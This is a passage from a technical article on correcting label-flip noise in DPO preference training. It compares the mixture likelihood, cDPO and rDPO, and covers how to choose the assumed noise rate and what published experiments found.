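The log-odds add up only at the true rate, but checking this takes many labels. For the difference to reach two standard errors, each of the three pairs needs about 2,400 labels to rule out a rate of zero and about 12,000 to rule out 0.15. The check also requires strong preferences, because flips shrink all weak preferences by nearly the same factor. With gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the difference at an assumed rate of zero is only 0.0015.

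The check can't be run on common datasets. HH-RLHF has two answers per prompt. UltraFeedback has four, but the version that Nishimori and colleagues and many others train on keeps only two. Restoring the other answers would not help much, because labels derived from one set of scores always rank the answers consistently.

### Failures of Bradley-Terry that look like noise

The three-answer check attributes every failure of the log-odds to add up to flips, but other causes produce the same pattern. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes and one annotator in five has exactly the opposite tastes to the rest, with every reward gap reversed. The observed preference is then

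q = 0.8 × sigmoid(gap) + 0.2 × (1 − sigmoid(gap)) = 0.2 + 0.6 × sigmoid(gap)

This is the formula for epsilon = 0.2, so the check would return a noise rate of 0.2 however many answers it used. Records of who labelled which pair could separate the two cases, since dissenters would consistently go against the majority, while flips would be scattered over all annotators.

Under uniform noise, q still rises with the reward gap. So if most labels rank A above B and B above C, the share ranking A above C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity. Data that clearly violate it contain something besides uniform flips.

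In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found such violations when they asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The violations exceeded sampling noise in nearly every combination of model and task. They explain the violations as a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent. Their statistical model also lets each choice be random with probability alpha, which is uniform noise with epsilon = alpha/2. Each task has 50 items and 1,225 pairs, which gives many more equations than unknowns, yet they still call the full model "liable to be unidentifiable". On synthetic data, they recovered the parameters well with up to four orderings and less well with five.

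Uneven attention is another rival explanation. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the observed log-odds of a pair as

default + attention × reward gap

Attention is a non-negative number that measures how strongly the choice responds to the gap. The default is a pull towards one answer regardless of merit, such as one caused by its position or format. A near-even split can then mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that annotators missed a large difference between them.

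Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. If defaults may differ between pairs, any rewards can fit the data, because each default can be set to the observed log-odds minus attention times the reward gap. If all defaults are zero, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair can fit, given a suitable attention value for each pair. In the three-answer example, the log-odds of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99 can arise without flips, because attention values of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.49 produce them from the same reward gaps.

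The result depends on letting attention or defaults vary freely between pairs. If there are no defaults and attention is the same everywhere, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with all rewards multiplied by one constant. The result also covers only passively collected labels. Xing suggests that extra measurements, such as response times, could help recover the rewards.

Real votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model by a small but detectable amount. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, covering 74 pairings of 32 chatbots. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (measured by their squares) unexplained, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Xing notes that pooling votes over prompts and users can itself cause such a departure. In the three-answer example, flips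 at a rate of 0.2 leave only about 0.5% unexplained. Departures as large as those in the Arena votes could therefore hide the effect of the flips or be mistaken for it.

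## Corrections that take the rate as known

A practitioner who has estimated the noise rate from a trusted subset, or guessed it, can put it into the DPO loss through a mixture likelihood, label smoothing, or an unbiased loss. Each method applies one assumed rate, epsilon', to every pair, which is why Luo and colleagues call label smoothing and the unbiased loss global corrections. The examples below use epsilon' = 0.2 and assume this is the true rate.

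### The mixture likelihood

The most direct correction changes what the model predicts. In DPO, sigmoid(m) is the predicted chance that an error-free annotator prefers the marked winner, but the dataset contains labels recorded after errors. The formula for q converts one into the other, which gives the loss

−log[(1 − epsilon') sigmoid(m) + epsilon' sigmoid(−m)]

Statisticians call the expression in brackets a mixture likelihood, because a recorded label may be either correct or flipped. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used the same idea to allow for random responses from people comparing video clips.

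The predicted chance of a recorded label never falls below 0.2, so this loss never exceeds −log 0.2, or 1.61, whereas the plain DPO loss grows without limit as m becomes more negative. When m is strongly negative, the label is probably flipped according to the model, and the pair gets less weight in the gradient than it would in plain DPO. At m = −2, for example, the model gives the marked winner a 12% chance of being the better answer, and by Bayes' rule the label has only a 35% chance of being correct. The gradient weight on this pair is 0.23, compared with 0.88 in plain DPO.

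The drawback is that a model that is confidently wrong about a pair learns little from a correct label. At m = −4, the weight is only 0.05 and the loss is nearly flat, so training can leave the pair misranked. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also builds its loss by maximum likelihood, but with a separate flip probability for each pair.

### Label smoothing

The mixture loss takes the logarithm of a weighted average. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a simpler loss. With L(m) for the DPO loss, −log sigmoid(m), it is

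(1 − epsilon')L(m) + epsilon' L(−m)

L(−m) is the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that, by Jensen's inequality, the simpler loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss. The two are equal at m = 0, and the gap between them widens as the margin grows. At m = 2, the simpler loss is 0.53 and the mixture loss is 0.32.

Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, proposed this loss in a 2023 note as conservative DPO, or cDPO. It applies label smoothing, a technique borrowed from classification, to preference pairs. Each label is treated as an 80–20 split in favour of the marked winner instead of a certainty.

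Smoothing is useful when each pair has only one label. Plain DPO then keeps pushing the margin m towards infinity, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned, while the cDPO loss for a single label is lowest at sigmoid(m) = 0.8, or m = 1.39. Smoothing therefore limits how firmly a model can memorise a flipped label, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips on the preferences.

### The unbiased loss

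Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. They designed its loss so that the average over possible label flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) had derived this technique for ordinary classification with known error rates.

The derivation takes two equations. Consider a pair whose margin would be m under the error-free label. Let A be the corrected loss if the record is right and B the corrected loss if it is flipped. The average must be L(m). If the error-free label were the other way round, A and B would swap roles and the average would have to be L(−m):

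(1 − epsilon')A + epsilon' B = L(m)

(1 − epsilon')B + epsilon' A = L(−m)

Solving for A gives the rDPO loss for a recorded label with margin m:

[(1 − epsilon')L(m) − epsilon' L(−m)] / (1 − 2 epsilon')

Where cDPO adds a share of the loss for the reversed label, rDPO subtracts it and rescales the result.

To check that the average is right when epsilon' = epsilon, weight the two possible records by their probabilities. Leaving out the common divisor 1 − 2 epsilon, the sum is

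(1 − epsilon)[(1 − epsilon)L(m) − epsilon L(−m)] + epsilon[(1 − epsilon)L(−m) − epsilon L(m)]

The two terms in L(−m) cancel. The terms in L(m) sum to ((1 − epsilon)² − epsilon²) L(m), which equals (1 − 2 epsilon) L(m). Dividing by 1 − 2 epsilon leaves L(m), the clean DPO loss.

This proof does not depend on the form of L, so Chowdhury and colleagues extend the correction to other preference losses, to the training of separate reward models, and to rankings of more than two answers. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a variant of DPO that scores answers segment by segment. The DPO loss is convenient because it remains convex in the margin after correction. Natarajan and colleagues prove this for the logistic loss, which has the same form, and note that the correction makes the hinge loss,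 another common loss, non-convex.

The proof depends on how the flips arise. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which uses rDPO as a baseline, describes the correction as unbiased when flips are independent and identically distributed. That condition fails when an attacker chooses which labels to reverse or an annotator errs more often on hard pairs.

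### How hard each label pushes

Because sigmoid(m) / sigmoid(−m) = exp(m), the loss for the reversed label is simply L(m) + m. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

cDPO: L(m) + epsilon' × m

rDPO: L(m) − [epsilon' / (1 − 2 epsilon')] × m

So cDPO is DPO with a penalty on the margin, and rDPO is DPO with a bonus for it. Chowdhury and colleagues state the resulting gradient weights as a lemma. DPO's weight is sigmoid(−m). cDPO's is lower by epsilon', and rDPO's is higher by epsilon' / (1 − 2 epsilon'), which is one third when epsilon' = 0.2.

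| Margin m of the recorded label | DPO | Mixture | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

The weight in cDPO becomes negative above a margin of 1.39, so training then reduces the margin in favour of the labelled winner, whereas the weight in rDPO is always at least one third, so training keeps increasing the margin however large it already is.

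These opposite corrections can share one setting in software. In TRL, a widely used library for training language models, practitioners set the flip probability with the `label_smoothing` argument. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the argument as serving both cDPO and robust DPO, so a value of 0.2 can lower every gradient weight or raise it, depending on the chosen loss. The default is 0, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page. At that value robust DPO reduces to plain DPO, so selecting the robust loss without setting a rate leaves label noise uncorrected.

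rDPO gives flipped labels more weight than plain DPO does, as well as correct ones. At m = −2 its weight is 1.21, against 0.88 for plain DPO, although a label that the model ranks so low is quite likely to be wrong. The extra weight still favours correct labels overall, because each label gets the same amount and correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

Suppose 100 annotators label a pair on which all error-free annotators would agree, with 80 correct labels and 20 flipped ones, and the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 2. In plain DPO, the correct labels push the margin up by 80 × 0.12, about 9.5, and the flipped ones push it down by 20 × 0.88, about 17.6. The net push is −8.1, so training reduces the margin. In rDPO, the correct labels push it up by 80 × 0.45, about 36.2, and the flipped ones push it down by 20 × 1.21, about 24.3. The net push is +11.9, exactly what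 100 clean labels would give in plain DPO. The totals match because rDPO adds one third to the weight of every label, which raises the net push by (80 − 20) × 1/3 = 20, the same amount by which the flips had lowered it.

This balance holds only on average, and individual labels become more erratic. In the same example, the rDPO loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. Their weighted average is 0.13, the clean loss, but the standard deviation is 1.33, ten times as large. From the variance formula that Chowdhury and colleagues derive, the standard deviation is

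√(epsilon(1 − epsilon)) × |m| / (1 − 2 epsilon)

It grows with the margin, and without limit as epsilon approaches one half. Plain DPO does not have the divisor 1 − 2 epsilon, so the figure would be 0.8.

### What each loss learns from the same labels

With enough labels, a model learns the preference at which the upward and downward pushes balance. The results for the earlier pair, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.74, are as follows.

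| Loss | Learned preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Mixture likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| cDPO | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The mixture loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the recorded label equals q. Setting 0.2 + 0.6s = 0.74 gives s = 0.9, the clean preference. The rDPO loss, averaged over the label noise, equals the clean DPO loss, so the two have the same minimum.

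cDPO leaves the model further from the clean preference than no correction would. The formula (1 − epsilon')q + epsilon'(1 − q) gives 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. This is the flip formula applied to q, so cDPO has the same effect as flipping the recorded labels again at random. Two rounds of flips at 0.2 amount to one round at 0.32, since a label ends up wrong when exactly one of the two rounds reverses it. A practitioner who gives cDPO the true rate therefore gets, on average, what plain DPO would learn from data with 32% flips, which still favours the majority response but less strongly.

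Chowdhury and colleagues object to both the mixture and cDPO because neither loss averages to the clean DPO loss. This bias moves the minimum for cDPO but not for the mixture, whose loss has different values from the clean one but is lowest at the same preference. An unbiased loss is one way to obtain the right answer, and maximum likelihood is another. If the noise model and the Bradley-Terry model are both correct, standard theory favours maximum likelihood, because no other regular estimator is more precise in large samples.

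The two losses also differ when labels are few. With a single label per pair, both favour an ever larger margin, as plain DPO does. As the margin grows, the gradient weight fades to zero under the mixture, but under rDPO it never drops below one third, and the loss falls towards minus infinity. A model flexible enough to memorise its training set can therefore keep lowering the rDPO loss indefinitely, on flipped labels as well as correct ones. Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded losses, and Chowdhury and colleagues assume a limit on the size of the model's parameters. In practice, early stopping and generalisation between similar pairs have to limit the margin.

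### The error bound and its price in data

Chowdhury and colleagues also bound how much reward a model trained with rDPO can lose compared with the best possible model. With high probability, the loss of reward is at most of the order of

√kappa / (gamma × beta × (1 − 2 epsilon)) × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of preference pairs and d is the number of trained parameters. Kappa is small when the starting model's answers vary in all the ways that matter for the task. Gamma is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the range of margins the model could produce, so it is tiny if large margins are possible.

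The bound assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards, and uniform flips at a known rate below one half. It also assumes that the starting model generated the answers and that the collected pairs cover every direction in which the features of answers can vary. The most restrictive assumption is that the model is log-linear, meaning that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. For a full neural network, the theorem on the parameters contains a further term that does not shrink as n grows, so it doesn't show that a fully trained language model converges to the right answer, even with unlimited data and the correct rate. The analysis also concerns the exact minimum of the loss, which real training rarely reaches. Im and Li instead study noisy preference optimisation after a limited number of steps.

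The bound is more useful for comparing noise rates. To keep the bound constant as epsilon rises, n must grow in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2 epsilon)².

| Noise rate epsilon | Factor | Noisy pairs that match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 27,800 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 62,500 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 250,000 |

These figures are only a rough guide because they compare two upper bounds, but a calculation for one pair gives a similar result. Estimating p by inverting the formula for q divides any sampling error in q by 1 − 2 epsilon. At a noise rate of 0.2, a pair with evenly split preferences needs 2.8 times as many labels as it would without flips to reach the same precision. A pair with p = 0.9 needs 5.9 times as many, because flips also make its labels more variable. The mixture likelihood gives the same estimate for a single pair, so it needs just as many labels. The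 flips create this need for extra data, and rDPO cannot remove it.

The classification experiments by Natarajan and colleagues show how label noise can hurt a corrected loss on small datasets. They flipped labels in six standard benchmarks and tuned the assumed rates on noisy validation data. On a heart-disease dataset of 270 items, their corrected logistic loss reached 83% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped, but only 57% with 40% flipped, where always guessing the larger class would have scored about 56%. By the factor in the table, 270 labels at a rate of 0.4 are worth about 11 clean ones. The loss did much better when the pattern was simple, reaching 98.5% accuracy with 40% of labels flipped on artificial data that a straight line could separate.

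### The original experiments with rDPO

The 2024 paper tested rDPO on two tasks, and later comparisons start from its results. One task was to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, given the first 20 tokens of real reviews as prompts. GPT-2 large, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on such reviews, wrote four continuations for each prompt, which made six pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They flipped each label with probability 0.4, then trained on 10,000 pairs.

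| Training method | Mean reward after 400 steps | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Two other preference losses, SLiC and IPO, scored 0.90 and 0.82 after 1,000 steps. The standard deviation for plain DPO was 0.32, about what one would see if 88% of reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. So roughly one review in eight was clearly negative, compared with almost none for rDPO.

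The low score of cDPO fits the analysis above. The classifier's score decided every clean label, so p = 1 and q = 0.6 for all pairs. The target margin is then 0.41 for plain DPO but only 0.08 for cDPO with an assumed rate of 0.4, so cDPO barely changes the model. The correct target, which rDPO uses, is an unlimited margin.

The task suits rDPO for other reasons too. The goal is a positive tone for every prompt, so even if 10,000 labels at this noise rate are only as informative as 400 clean ones, that may be enough to learn it. The scores also measure only sentiment, so a model that drifted far from natural text would not score lower as long as the classifier still rated its reviews positive.

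Smoothing did better when the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. At the same noise rate, the mean reward was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Neither comparison included the mixture likelihood, so the experiment cannot show whether rDPO improves on it.

The other task used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, HH-RLHF, with its original labels. Their noise rate is unknown, and the researchers tried four assumed rates before settling on 0.1. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the one labelled as preferred in the dataset, and reported the percentage improvement over the starting model.

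| Trained model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.20 | 18.34 | 24.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.78 | 39.16 | 51.20 |

The order is the same for both models and matches the theory, but rDPO's lead over plain DPO is much less certain than on the film reviews. Chowdhury and colleagues call the lead significant, but the three Llama-2-7B figures match 76/166, 65/166 and 85/166 to two decimals. This suggests that rDPO had only nine more wins than DPO, a gap that chance could easily produce.

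## Choosing a rate and the cost of choosing wrongly

rDPO recovers the clean preference when the assumed rate equals the true one. In practice the assumed rate will be somewhat too low or too high. If it is too low, the model keeps part of the shrinkage that flips cause. If it is too high, some margins have no finite target, and training pushes them up for as long as it runs.

### What rDPO learns from a wrong rate

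The gradient weights show what the model learns. Let c = epsilon' / (1 − 2 epsilon'), the amount that rDPO adds to every weight, and let s be the model's implied chance that the first answer of a pair is better. A share q of the labels pulls the margin up with weight 1 − s + c, and the rest pull it down with weight s + c. The two forces balance at s = q + (2q − 1)c, which simplifies to

s = (q − epsilon') / (1 − 2 epsilon')

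This is the formula that inverts q, with the assumed rate in place of the true one. The table applies it to the earlier pair with p = 0.9, a true rate of 0.2 and q = 0.74. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of the better answer grow when beta is 0.5.

| Assumed rate epsilon' | Learned preference | Target margin | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 16 |
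| 0.15 | 0.84 | 1.68 | 29 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 81 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 2,401 |
| 0.30 | none (formula gives 1.10) | infinite | unlimited |

Overestimating the noise rate by 0.05 raises the margin by 1.69, more than three times the 0.52 reduction from underestimating it by the same amount.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives the general rule:

s − 0.5 = [(1 − 2 epsilon) / (1 − 2 epsilon')] × (p − 0.5)

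If the assumed rate is too low, the factor in square brackets is below 1, and rDPO learns what plain DPO would learn from less noisy data. For example, assuming a rate of 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2 leaves an effective noise rate of 0.125. If the assumed rate is too high, the factor exceeds 1, and the corrected probabilities for the strongest preferences exceed 1 as well. With a true rate of 0.2 and an assumed rate of 0.25, the margin grows without bound for every pair with a clean preference probability of at least 0.92, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.4. This threshold falls to 0.83 at an assumed rate of 0.3 and to 0.67 at 0.4.

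The factor is positive for every assumed rate below one half, so a wrong guess never reverses a majority preference. It changes only the strength of each learned preference, and therefore how far the trained model moves from the reference model.

Beta also controls how far the model moves from the reference model. For weak preferences, assuming a noise rate of epsilon' has nearly the same effect as multiplying beta by 1 − 2 epsilon' in plain DPO, so assuming 10% flips is about like lowering beta by a fifth. An experiment that tunes the rate for rDPO but holds beta fixed for DPO therefore can't show whether the correction helped or the model only needed to move further.

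The mixture likelihood has the same target margin as rDPO, including the infinite margin at an assumed rate of 0.3, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so the margin rises more and more slowly. cDPO always pulls q towards one half, so at an assumed rate of 0.3 its learned preference is 0.596 and its margin is 0.39. No assumed rate below one half makes cDPO's margin infinite as long as annotators sometimes disagree.

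### A loss without a lower bound

The rDPO loss for one label, L(m) − c × m, falls without limit as the margin m grows, even if the assumed noise rate epsilon' is exactly right. At epsilon' = 0.2, the loss is about −10 at a margin of 30 and −100 at a margin of 300.

The correction works only when correct and flipped labels share a margin, either because several people labelled the same pair or because the model treats similar pairs alike. If k labels share a margin, their total rDPO loss has a finite minimum only if the fraction that disagree with the majority exceeds epsilon'. Otherwise, the margin grows without limit as the loss is minimised. The binomial distribution gives the chance of this for the example pair, with the correct rate of 0.2.

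| Labels sharing one margin | Chance of no finite minimum, rDPO | Chance of no finite minimum, plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 20 | 38% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10% | practically 0 |

When each pair has one label and the model fits each label separately, every margin grows without bound, and 26% of them favour the answer that most annotators would reject.

Plain DPO has the same defect with one label, but its gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows. In a simplified calculation where a margin moves at a speed equal to its gradient weight, plain DPO takes about 3,000 units of time to go from 0 to 8, whereas rDPO at an assumed rate of 0.2 takes about 20. Real margins depend on shared parameters and do not move independently, so only the contrast between the two times is informative. A run short enough to keep plain DPO from memorising labels may still be long enough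 for rDPO to memorise them.

### Early stopping and regularisation

Early stopping limits how much the margins can change. It helps if the model learns patterns common to many pairs before it memorises individual labels. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones on a common pattern, so their combined updates move the model towards the correct preference. Memorising a flipped label requires changes that improve the fit only on that pair.

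The experiments don't establish a stopping point that suits every run. In the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO's mean reward stayed at 0.99 from step 200 to the end of the run at step 1,000. With 16 pairs per step, the run made only 1.6 passes over the data. This is good evidence that rDPO is stable in a short run on a task with one simple pattern, but it does not test what happens when a model sees each flipped label many times.

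Results from longer runs conflict. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarise forum posts, using data with 20% added flips. The win rate of plain DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. On UltraFeedback, also with 20% flips, Luo and colleagues found that win rates against a fixed opponent rose between the first and second pass, from 30.1% to 41.7% for plain DPO and from 30.1% to 46.6% for rDPO with the injected rate. They trained a smaller model through LoRA, a method that adjusts only small added matrices, and this setup leaves less room to memorise the data. The correction in rDPO showed a benefit after two passes but not after one, so a comparison of assumed rates can depend on when training stops.

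Regularisation penalises large margins by adding (lambda/2) × m² to the loss, so the loss on each label is lowest at a finite margin. With lambda = 0.1 and an assumed rate of 0.2, that margin is 3.6 for a single label. But the same penalty lowers the target for the example pair from 2.20 to 1.24 even with unlimited labels, which restores most of the shrinkage that the correction was supposed to remove. A weaker penalty shrinks the target less but allows a larger margin on a memorised flipped label, so the strength of the penalty must also be chosen.

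The theory behind rDPO rules out infinite margins by assuming a limit on the size of the parameters. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues add a very small penalty on squared parameters to every method, chosen to leave the estimates from clean labels almost unbiased.

Another option is a loss whose corrected form has a minimum. IPO, the alternative to DPO that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, uses the squared distance between the log-ratio gap h (the margin divided by beta) and a fixed target of 1/(2 beta). Applying the rDPO correction to it gives, apart from a constant,

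h² − h / [beta × (1 − 2 epsilon')]

whose minimum for a single label lies at h = 1 / [2 beta × (1 − 2 epsilon')]. No label can push the margin to infinity. The result is also exactly the ordinary IPO loss with beta multiplied by 1 − 2 epsilon'. In IPO the assumed rate and beta are therefore one setting, and anyone who tunes beta has already tuned the correction.

### Where the assumed rate comes from

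The quickest way to choose a rate is to use a published figure. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives 0.05 to 0.2 as a range that covers most real annotation noise. For the example pair, those two rates give target margins of 1.19 and 2.20. The often-repeated range of 20% to 40% is riskier, since its midpoint of 0.3 would leave the example pair without a finite target. Such figures mostly count disagreement rather than flips, so they tend to overestimate epsilon, which is the more harmful mistake.

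If the noise rate is uniform, the labels put an upper limit on it, which can rule out some of these figures. A practitioner can train plain DPO once, take the held-out pairs on which the model's margins are largest, and measure what share of the recorded labels disagree with the model. If 12% do, any assumed rate clearly above 0.12 is too high. The check cannot show how far below that limit the true rate is.

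Library defaults don't help in choosing a rate, since TRL's default of 0 applies no correction. Copying a value from someone else's training script is also unsafe, because cDPO and robust DPO use the same argument for the rate. A value of 0.3 makes training conservative in cDPO but may produce margins that keep growing in robust DPO.

A trusted sample gives an estimate of epsilon for the actual dataset. In the earlier example, 500 expert labels and a reward model as third judge put epsilon between about 0.16 and 0.24. For the example pair, those limits correspond to target margins of 1.76 and 3.22. With 2,000 expert labels, the interval narrows to about 0.18 to 0.22, and the margins range from 1.95 to 2.56. A value in the lower half of the interval is sensible, because overestimating epsilon does more harm than underestimating it.

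Even a trusted sample contains noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the same annotator may judge a pair differently at different times, and argues that this uncertainty is hard to remove with either better curation or more data. It calls the true preference distribution "an idealized and inaccessible object in practice". Random mistakes by the experts do little harm when setting a rate. In the earlier example, they lowered the estimate from 0.20 to 0.17, which reduces the target margin only from 2.20 to 1.85. Differences of taste between experts and annotators are more dangerous because they raise the estimate.

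### Tuning on held-out labels that are also noisy

The usual way to choose an unknown setting is to try several values and compare them on held-out data. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known noise rate in their theory but say they tune it by cross-validation in practice. They trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues with assumed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and compared the results on part of the test set. A rate of 0.1 gave the highest accuracy, measured as the share of pairs in which the trained model gave the marked winner a higher implied reward than the marked loser.

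That was the smallest value in the grid, so the best rate may be lower. The test labels came from the same kind of annotators as the training labels and presumably contain similar errors. The effect of these errors can be calculated for uniform noise. The remaining results in this part are derivations unless an experiment is cited.

Suppose a model agrees with error-free labels on a share A of pairs. The formula for q also holds for averages over pairs, so the accuracy measured on recorded labels is

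epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon)A

When the noise rate is below one half, noise preserves the ranking of models but shrinks the differences in their measured accuracy. With 20% of labels flipped, true accuracies of 70% and 72% are measured as 62% and 63.2%. If the two models rank one pair in ten differently, separating them by two standard errors would take about 1,000 clean pairs or about 2,800 noisy ones.

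Even with a larger test set, comparing accuracy does not identify epsilon. With ample data and a flexible model, every assumed rate below one half leads to the same ranking of the two answers in each pair, and therefore to the same accuracy. Any differences come from limited data, limited flexibility or the point at which training stopped. Tuning the assumed rate for these effects may still be worthwhile.

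Log-loss is sensitive to preference strength and does separate the candidates, but minimising it on noisy labels selects the wrong one, because it is lowest when the model predicts q, which is what plain DPO learns. The table shows the example pair, for which 0.2 is correct.

| Assumed rate | Accuracy, noisy labels | Log-loss, noisy labels | rDPO loss at the same rate, noisy labels | Log-loss, clean labels |
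|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.406 |
| 0.10 | 74% | 0.584 | 0.500 | 0.362 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 0.677 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 1.032 | 0.098 | 0.409 |

Accuracy is the same for every candidate, and log-loss on the noisy labels is lowest with no correction. Scoring each candidate with the rDPO loss at its own assumed rate instead favours the highest rate, because that loss keeps falling as the rate rises. The mixture likelihood at each candidate's own rate would give 0.573 in every row, since all the candidates predict the recorded labels equally well, which is the identifiability problem again.

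Only clean labels can identify the correct rate, and they also make it possible to measure the harm from assuming a wrong one. For this pair, assuming a rate of 0.25 is slightly worse than using plain DPO, which makes no correction. When the preference is weaker, the assumed rate can be further off before it does as much harm as plain DPO. For a pair with p = 0.7, it would have to reach about 0.28.

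The number of clean labels needed depends on the same preferences. Favouring a rate of 0.20 over 0.10 by two standard errors takes about 180 clean labels if every pair resembles the one in the table, and about 1,400 if p is 0.7 for every pair.

Even when test labels are clean, the model that predicts them most accurately may not write the best answers. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped. They measured its accuracy on clean test labels and the win rate of its answers against those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels. These are their averages after two passes, with the noise rate in cDPO and rDPO set to the fraction of labels flipped.

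| Method | Accuracy on clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| DPO | 65.2% | 40.7% |
| rDPO | 64.6% | 45.3% |

Ranking the methods by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by answer quality, so selecting on accuracy would have chosen cDPO, whose answers were the worst. The ideal procedure is to generate answers from each candidate model and have a reliable judge compare them, but the tuned rate then reflects the judge's preferences, including any bias toward longer answers.

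### The measured cost of an unnecessary correction

Two sets of experiments show what happens when a method corrects for flips that nobody has added. The larger comparison on language models comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested their own method against rDPO and cDPO. They trained two models on three datasets and had GPT-4 judge the answers. For the two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, GPT-4 compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. For TL;DR, which consists of forum posts, it compared them with the dataset's preferred summaries. The figures are win rates in per cent, first with the original labels and then with 40% of labels reversed.

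| Model and dataset | DPO, original | rDPO, original | cDPO, original | DPO, 40% | rDPO, 40% | cDPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.60 | 86.96 | 76.27 | 82.67 | 83.23 | 58.88 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.81 | 68.45 | 65.09 | 65.84 | 66.34 | 62.11 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.00 | 62.40 | 59.40 | 49.60 | 52.60 | 49.40 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.50 | 57.76 | 54.04 | 54.04 | 55.90 | 54.16 |
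| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.06 | 49.81 | 52.17 | 44.72 | 49.94 | 48.20 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.80 | 54.80 | 52.20 | 35.20 | 46.00 | 43.00 |

With the original labels, rDPO scored below DPO in all six comparisons, by 1.9 points on average. With 40% of labels reversed, it scored above DPO in all six, by 3.7 points on average. With 20% reversed, it scored below DPO in all three comparisons using Mistral-7B, by up to 2.4 points, but above DPO in all three using Llama-2-7B, by up to 6.6 points.

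Liang and colleagues gave these baselines an advantage by searching for the best assumed rate separately for each dataset and each level of added noise, with candidates up to 0.4. The smallest candidate was apparently 0.1, since a candidate of 0 would have made rDPO identical to DPO. The losses on the original labels therefore show the harm from having to assume that at least 10% of labels are flipped, even after a search for the best rate. A practitioner who guessed a higher rate without searching would probably see larger losses.

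The largest gap, 90.60 against 86.96, is also the least reliable. The DPO figure is the published score of Zephyr-7B-beta, which another team trained, possibly with different settings. Without that row, the average loss is 1.6 points. With 500 to 805 test prompts, chance alone produces differences of a few points, so no other single gap is convincing. The consistent direction is stronger evidence, because five losses in five comparisons would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the methods were equally good.

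The cDPO figures need more caution because the formula that Liang and colleagues print for cDPO swaps the weights, giving epsilon' to the recorded label and 1 − epsilon' to its reversal. Training with that formula at a rate below one half would favour the responses marked as losers. If the code contains the same error, the score of 76.27 does not measure cDPO. If the error is only in the text, the low scores fit the theory, since cDPO shrinks margins further whether or not the labels contain flips.

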